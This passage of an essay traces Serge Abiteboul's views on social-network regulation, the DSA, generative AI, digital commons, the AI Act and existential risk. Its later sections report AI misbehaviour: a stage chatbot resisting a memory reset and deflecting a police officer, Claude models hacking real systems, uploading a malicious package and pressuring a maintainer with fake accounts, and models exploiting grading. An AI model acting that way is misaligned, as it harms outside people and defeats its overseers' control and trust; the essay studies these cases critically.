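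He thought it would be even worse for a government to decide what people could say, and that this would in a way be the end of democracy. He wanted associations to help the regulator and the platforms set the targets. Civil-liberties groups would press for free speech and anti-racism groups for stricter moderation, and he considered both legitimate. He did not explain who would decide if they failed to agree.

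The report would give the government a lot of power by letting ministers set the size thresholds, define the details of the duties and approve the regulator's general rules. This is hard to reconcile with Abiteboul's own warning that politicians who are insulted online are tempted to pass a law against such insults. As a safeguard, he proposed a European regulator to coordinate the national ones and stop governments from over-regulating.

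Abiteboul's most concrete proposal for involving society was to treat the labelled posts used to train moderation algorithms as data of public interest. Researchers and associations would help build these datasets, and small companies could use them. Whoever labels the posts has a large influence on what an algorithm later flags, and only the biggest companies had enough labelled posts. He acknowledged that privacy law made the proposal difficult to carry out.

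He developed his ideas on regulation with Jean Cattan, a lawyer who advised Arcep's president from 2017 to 2020. They published *Nos réseaux sociaux, notre régulation* ("Our social networks, our regulation") in the journal *Le Grand Continent* in 2020, and Abiteboul cited the article in 2021 alongside the mission's report. Their book *We Are Social Media* (Abiteboul and Cattan, 2022), published in French as *Nous sommes les réseaux sociaux*, starts from the idea that the networks' main resource is the people who form the links. They refuse to leave people's lives in the hands of a few American companies, but they also oppose rules strict enough to sanitise the networks. They want more democratic participation, and they return to the 2017 idea of networks with other business models.

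Cattan (2025) later took this further on his own in *D'autres réseaux sociaux sont possibles*. He called for duties like those in telecoms law, where operators must connect to their rivals' networks. He also called for open protocols, which are shared technical rules that let different services exchange messages, such as those behind Mastodon and Bluesky. Open protocols would fill the gap in Abiteboul's 2017 plan, because users could change networks and still talk to their friends.

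### The objection from ARTICLE 19

The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 liked much of the French report, including its focus on transparency and the role it left to the courts. Its main criticism, in *France* (2019), was that the duty of care carried heavy fines but was not defined. It used the Christchurch attack of March 2019 as a test. Facebook said it had removed 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video within 24 hours, yet hundreds of thousands remained. ARTICLE 19 asked whether that was a failure of the system, and whether the duty would have required Facebook to switch off live video.

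The case also weakens the distinction between systems and posts, since a system's failure consists of many decisions about posts. A company that is unsure what it must remove will delete too much to be safe. It will probably also apply its own rules, which are often stricter than the law, so the state would in effect be strengthening private censorship. ARTICLE 19 preferred requiring the big platforms to open up a neutral version of their service, so that competitors could offer users other ways to rank and moderate the same posts. Cattan's later proposals are broadly similar.

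Abiteboul did not answer the organisation directly, but when a listener in Berlin asked about fines, he replied that they were only for companies that "refuse to play the game". In French telecoms, a public finding and six months to produce a plan were usually enough. He also wanted users to be able to appeal to a different human moderator.

His answer makes a sudden, ruinous fine less likely, but the duty remains vague. If a regulator and a company negotiate what it requires between themselves, users can hardly foresee what the company will delete or challenge the standard it applies. The team had left the details out of the law because they expected agile companies to evade fixed rules. That flexibility is an advantage, but ARTICLE 19 seems right that a law restricting speech needs more precision.

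### The Digital Services Act

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in October 2022. It shares the mission's basic approach of supervising how large platforms manage risk, but differs in important ways.

| | Mission's proposal (2019) | DSA (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rules apply to | Networks used by 10–20% of a country's population | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population |
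| Smaller platforms that misbehave | Regulator can apply the strictest rules | Lighter duties only |
| Central duty | A general duty of care | Assess and reduce listed risks, with a yearly independent audit |
| Main supervisor | The country where the harm occurs | The European Commission for the largest; for others, usually the country where they are based |
| Maximum fine | 4% of worldwide turnover | 6% of worldwide turnover |

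The DSA partly meets ARTICLE 19's objection, because it lists the risks that the largest platforms must assess, such as illegal content and harm to minors. Some of these risks, such as negative effects on "civic discourse", are still vague. In L'Humanité Magazine, Abiteboul wrote that platforms had to fight illegal or undesirable content, including disinformation. That is a little too broad, because the DSA does not order platforms to delete lawful posts, though the largest must reduce the risks that such posts can create.

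It also has no equivalent of the middle group that Abiteboul was proud of. The messaging service Telegram reported about 41 million monthly users in the EU in February 2024, just below the threshold for the strictest rules. Under the mission's scheme, a national regulator could have made Telegram subject to the rules after persistent failures, at least for its public channels.

France also did not get what it wanted on who should supervise the largest platforms. In an interview with Florian Forestier from about the end of 2023, Cattan doubted that the Commission could take all its decisions in good time. He said Arcep had 170 employees for French telecoms alone, while the Commission had little more than a hundred to supervise Europe's entire digital sector. He wanted national regulators to do more of the work.

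The Commission issued the first fine in December 2025, ordering X, formerly Twitter, to pay €120 million. It found that X's blue tick misled users about which accounts it had verified, that its archive of adverts was inadequate and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. As the mission had wanted, none of these findings depended on judging individual posts. But the case had taken two years, and the Commission was still investigating how X handled illegal content. Cattan's worry about speed looks justified, although staff numbers may not be the only cause of the delay.

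In early 2026 the Commission turned to platform design. In January it extended its investigation of X to the system that recommends posts. In February it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback and personalised recommendations were addictive enough to break the law. France was moving towards a minimum age for social networks. At a conference in March, recorded in e-Enfance's *Protection des mineurs en ligne* (2026), the chair asked a panel of politicians and regulators whether to act first on age or on design. An age limit is much easier to define than a duty of care, but it does not change how the networks rank posts for people old enough to use them.

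## Generative AI, the AI Act and existential risk, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the EU adopted the DSA. Over the next two years, Abiteboul addressed generative AI in two works: a comic play about a household chatbot and a study of digital commons, which are online resources that a community shares and maintains. Both are mainly about what AI companies and their products do to people, rather than machines escaping control.

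### A household chatbot on stage

The play *Qui a hacké Garoutzia ?* ("Who hacked Garoutzia?"), by Abiteboul, Devillers and Dowek (2023), follows a chatbot through three successive owners. Laurence Devillers is a professor of AI at the Sorbonne who studies emotional interaction between people and machines. The play opened in Avignon in July 2023, but the three writers had registered their first script in August 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

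In the first act the chatbot, then named Garou, runs the home of Aurline, a romantic novelist. It orders her vodka, plans her meals and arranges the medical tests that reveal her Alzheimer's disease. When she doubts the diagnosis, it replies that it has all her data. When she asks it for a drug to end her life, it refuses because the laws of robotics forbid it. Aurline's niece then offers to look on the dark web, and Aurline takes the pills with Garou beside her. People get round the rule that the machine obeys, which fits the 2017 book's view that people make the decisions.

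The second act fits that view less well. The laws also require a chatbot to lose its memory when it changes owner. But when a police officer questions Garou about the murder of its second owner, the chatbot lets slip the name of Aurline's cat. The officer asks what its "IA-watcher" has been doing, and Garou tells her to drop the subject. It had earlier told Aurline that nobody designed it to fear death, but that it saw a reset as an enormous waste because it would lose everything it had learned in order to serve people better. This is close to Bostrom's argument that a machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown simply because shutdown would interfere with its task. Though its lines are not forecasts, the comedy presents the problem without assuming malice, which the 2017 book did not do.

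The play's three authors give their own view in a press file, Binaire's *Qui a hacké Garoutzia ?* (2024). They write that the better machines imitate emotional and social intelligence, the more the distinction between humans and machines may blur, and that this could let machines influence "our behaviour and our emotions". Abiteboul and Dowek had also described a blurred border in 2017, but as a conclusion about what intelligence is. By the time of the play, they were concerned about what a machine that seems human can do to the person talking to it. Devillers's research probably explains part of this change.

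Later experiments support the concern. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts it had no clear advantage. Garou has far more information than that about Aurline, so Abiteboul's worry about influence is partly his older worry about personal data. He had criticised voice assistants over privacy in 2018.

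Real chatbots' refusals are less dependable than Garou's, because they come from training and nobody can give a chatbot a law of robotics that always holds. In August 2025, as the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

### The commons that trained the models

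Abiteboul's most direct criticism of generative AI is in *Les Communs numériques*, his slides for a university talk on 19 March 2024 (Abiteboul, 2024). He treats AI as the latest subject to emerge in the study of commons and calls it an example of "pillage". AI systems, he writes, exist only thanks to the commons that trained them, but do not contribute to them. He notes that much AI software is open, though not OpenAI's, and that training data come on a massive scale from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. He also mentions that *Le Monde* had negotiated payment from OpenAI for its articles. A newspaper can bargain because it owns what it publishes, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers have already given everyone permission to reuse their work.

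"Pillage" is an odd word for copying Wikipedia to train a model, given the talk's account of how commons fail. Landowners who enclosed English pastures drove the peasants out, and villagers who overfish a shared pond empty it. Abiteboul explains that digital resources are different because one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else, but too few people may bother to produce them. Copying Wikipedia therefore does no damage by itself, though Wikipedia would suffer if people stopped contributing because they get their answers from a chatbot.

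There is good evidence of this. In *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms*, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there fell by about 25% relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Copying also adds to server costs, which the slides leave out. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic.

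Some AI companies now pay the Wikimedia Foundation. In January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among the customers of its paid data service. But money does not replace lost volunteers, and the commons face other pressures. Wikimédia France's *Vers une société des communs* (2026) warns that unverifiable synthetic content is saturating the web and damaging citizens' trust.

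The complaint extends what Abiteboul said in 2017 about a few companies concentrating the world's data. The remedy he proposed then, the personal information management system, would not protect an encyclopedia that belongs to no one. His slides list how to design laws that protect the commons as one of the open questions.

That year he published a book with François Bancilhon, a company director and former researcher, *Vive les communs numériques !* ("Long live the digital commons!"). In a short text about the book dated 9 July, *Richness of the digital commons, with Serge Abiteboul and François Bancilhon*, Abiteboul and Bancilhon (2024) write that many digital problems "cannot be solved by technical solutions, laws and regulations alone". They also want committed communities, and they accuse both governments and companies of trying to enclose the commons. They do not apply these arguments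 to AI. The text puts less weight on the state than Abiteboul's 2021 article did, although communities that can organise an encyclopedia have little power over a company that has already copied it.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm. High-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, are legal, but providers must check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Chatbot providers must ensure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, and most other uses carry few duties. Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess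 and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The main high-risk duties were also originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

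Abiteboul gave his talk on the commons six days after the European Parliament approved the AI Act. Neither his slides nor his July text with Bancilhon mentions the Act, so they do not show whether he supported or criticized it.

The Act only partly addresses the harms he describes. The summary of training data helps people see which commons a company has used, but does not oblige the company to give anything back. The rule on chatbots would not help Aurline, who knows that Garou is a machine and is attached to it anyway. The duties on the most powerful models are closer to what the Facebook mission proposed in 2019, because they make a company answer for how it manages risk.

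### A tool under human choice

The slides, the text with Bancilhon and the authors' note on the play do not discuss human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Abiteboul's fullest reply to such fears is still the 2017 argument that algorithms have no intentions and will be what people want them to be. He also gave a lecture whose title states that there is "nothing magical" about AI. Mages lists the recording without a date in *IntelligenceS ArtificielleS*, so it may be older than ChatGPT.

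Other French writers have put the case more strongly. An essay in the online review La Vie des idées (2025) treats the idea that AI will surpass humans as a myth. Its example is the March 2023 open letter, signed by Elon Musk and others, about "digital minds" that might threaten humanity. According to the essay, the philosopher Gilbert Simondon was already criticising such ideas about technology as myths in the 1960s.

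However, a machine can be dangerous without being magical, and some of the people warning about AI helped to invent it. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's models, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it. *'Sock Puppets'* (2026), in Forbes Australia, reports both remarks. Christiano's reason is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. If so, training produces algorithms that do well on what people measure, which may be quite different from what people want.

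The three-year forecast is very specific, but anyone can check its mechanism against how models behave now. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

Human error explains much of this. According to Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, which let them reach real systems. The models attacked because people had asked them to, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. It still judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly, which the configuration mistake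 does not explain.

In a separate test in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The model's cyber safeguards were off, and the UK AI Security Institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating Alignment Failures in AISI's Incident* (2026) examined whether a false briefing could excuse such behaviour. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to judge.

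People still have to answer for these attacks, as Abiteboul would insist. Anthropic trained the model, and the institute gave it internet access. But neither wanted it to attack a stranger, so the model was not what they wanted it to be. The attacks also did not require the evil intentions that Abiteboul and Dowek dismiss as fantasy. The model pursued the goal the testers had set and ignored something they cared about, much as Russell had predicted.

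Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked outside systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing, so the law may not apply to such cases.

One can take all this seriously and still put present harms first. Biased hiring software and the decline of Stack Overflow affect people today, and a regulator can measure them and test whether a remedy works, which nobody can do with a takeover. But a takeover might be irreversible, so waiting until someone can measure it would be a poor plan.

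The order of priority matters most if attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. Hoes and Gilardi tested this on more than 10,000 people in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and immediate harms remained their greater concern. The result does not rule out competition between the two in parliament, where time is limited. But some rules address both dangers, such as a duty to test models and report incidents, which is useful against discrimination and loss of control.

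In 2021, Abiteboul demanded that people decide collectively which powers to hand to algorithms. He was thinking of decisions such as policing and sentencing, but the demand applies at least as well to systems that might escape control. Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI veut freiner la course à la superintelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, now want common limits on the most advanced models, and want further progress to depend on how well safety measures work. Common limits would ease each laboratory's fear that a rival will overtake it if it slows down. Altman and Brockman did not specify how the limits would work. By the standard Abiteboul applied to Facebook in 2019, the companies should not decide that themselves, even if they would do it well.
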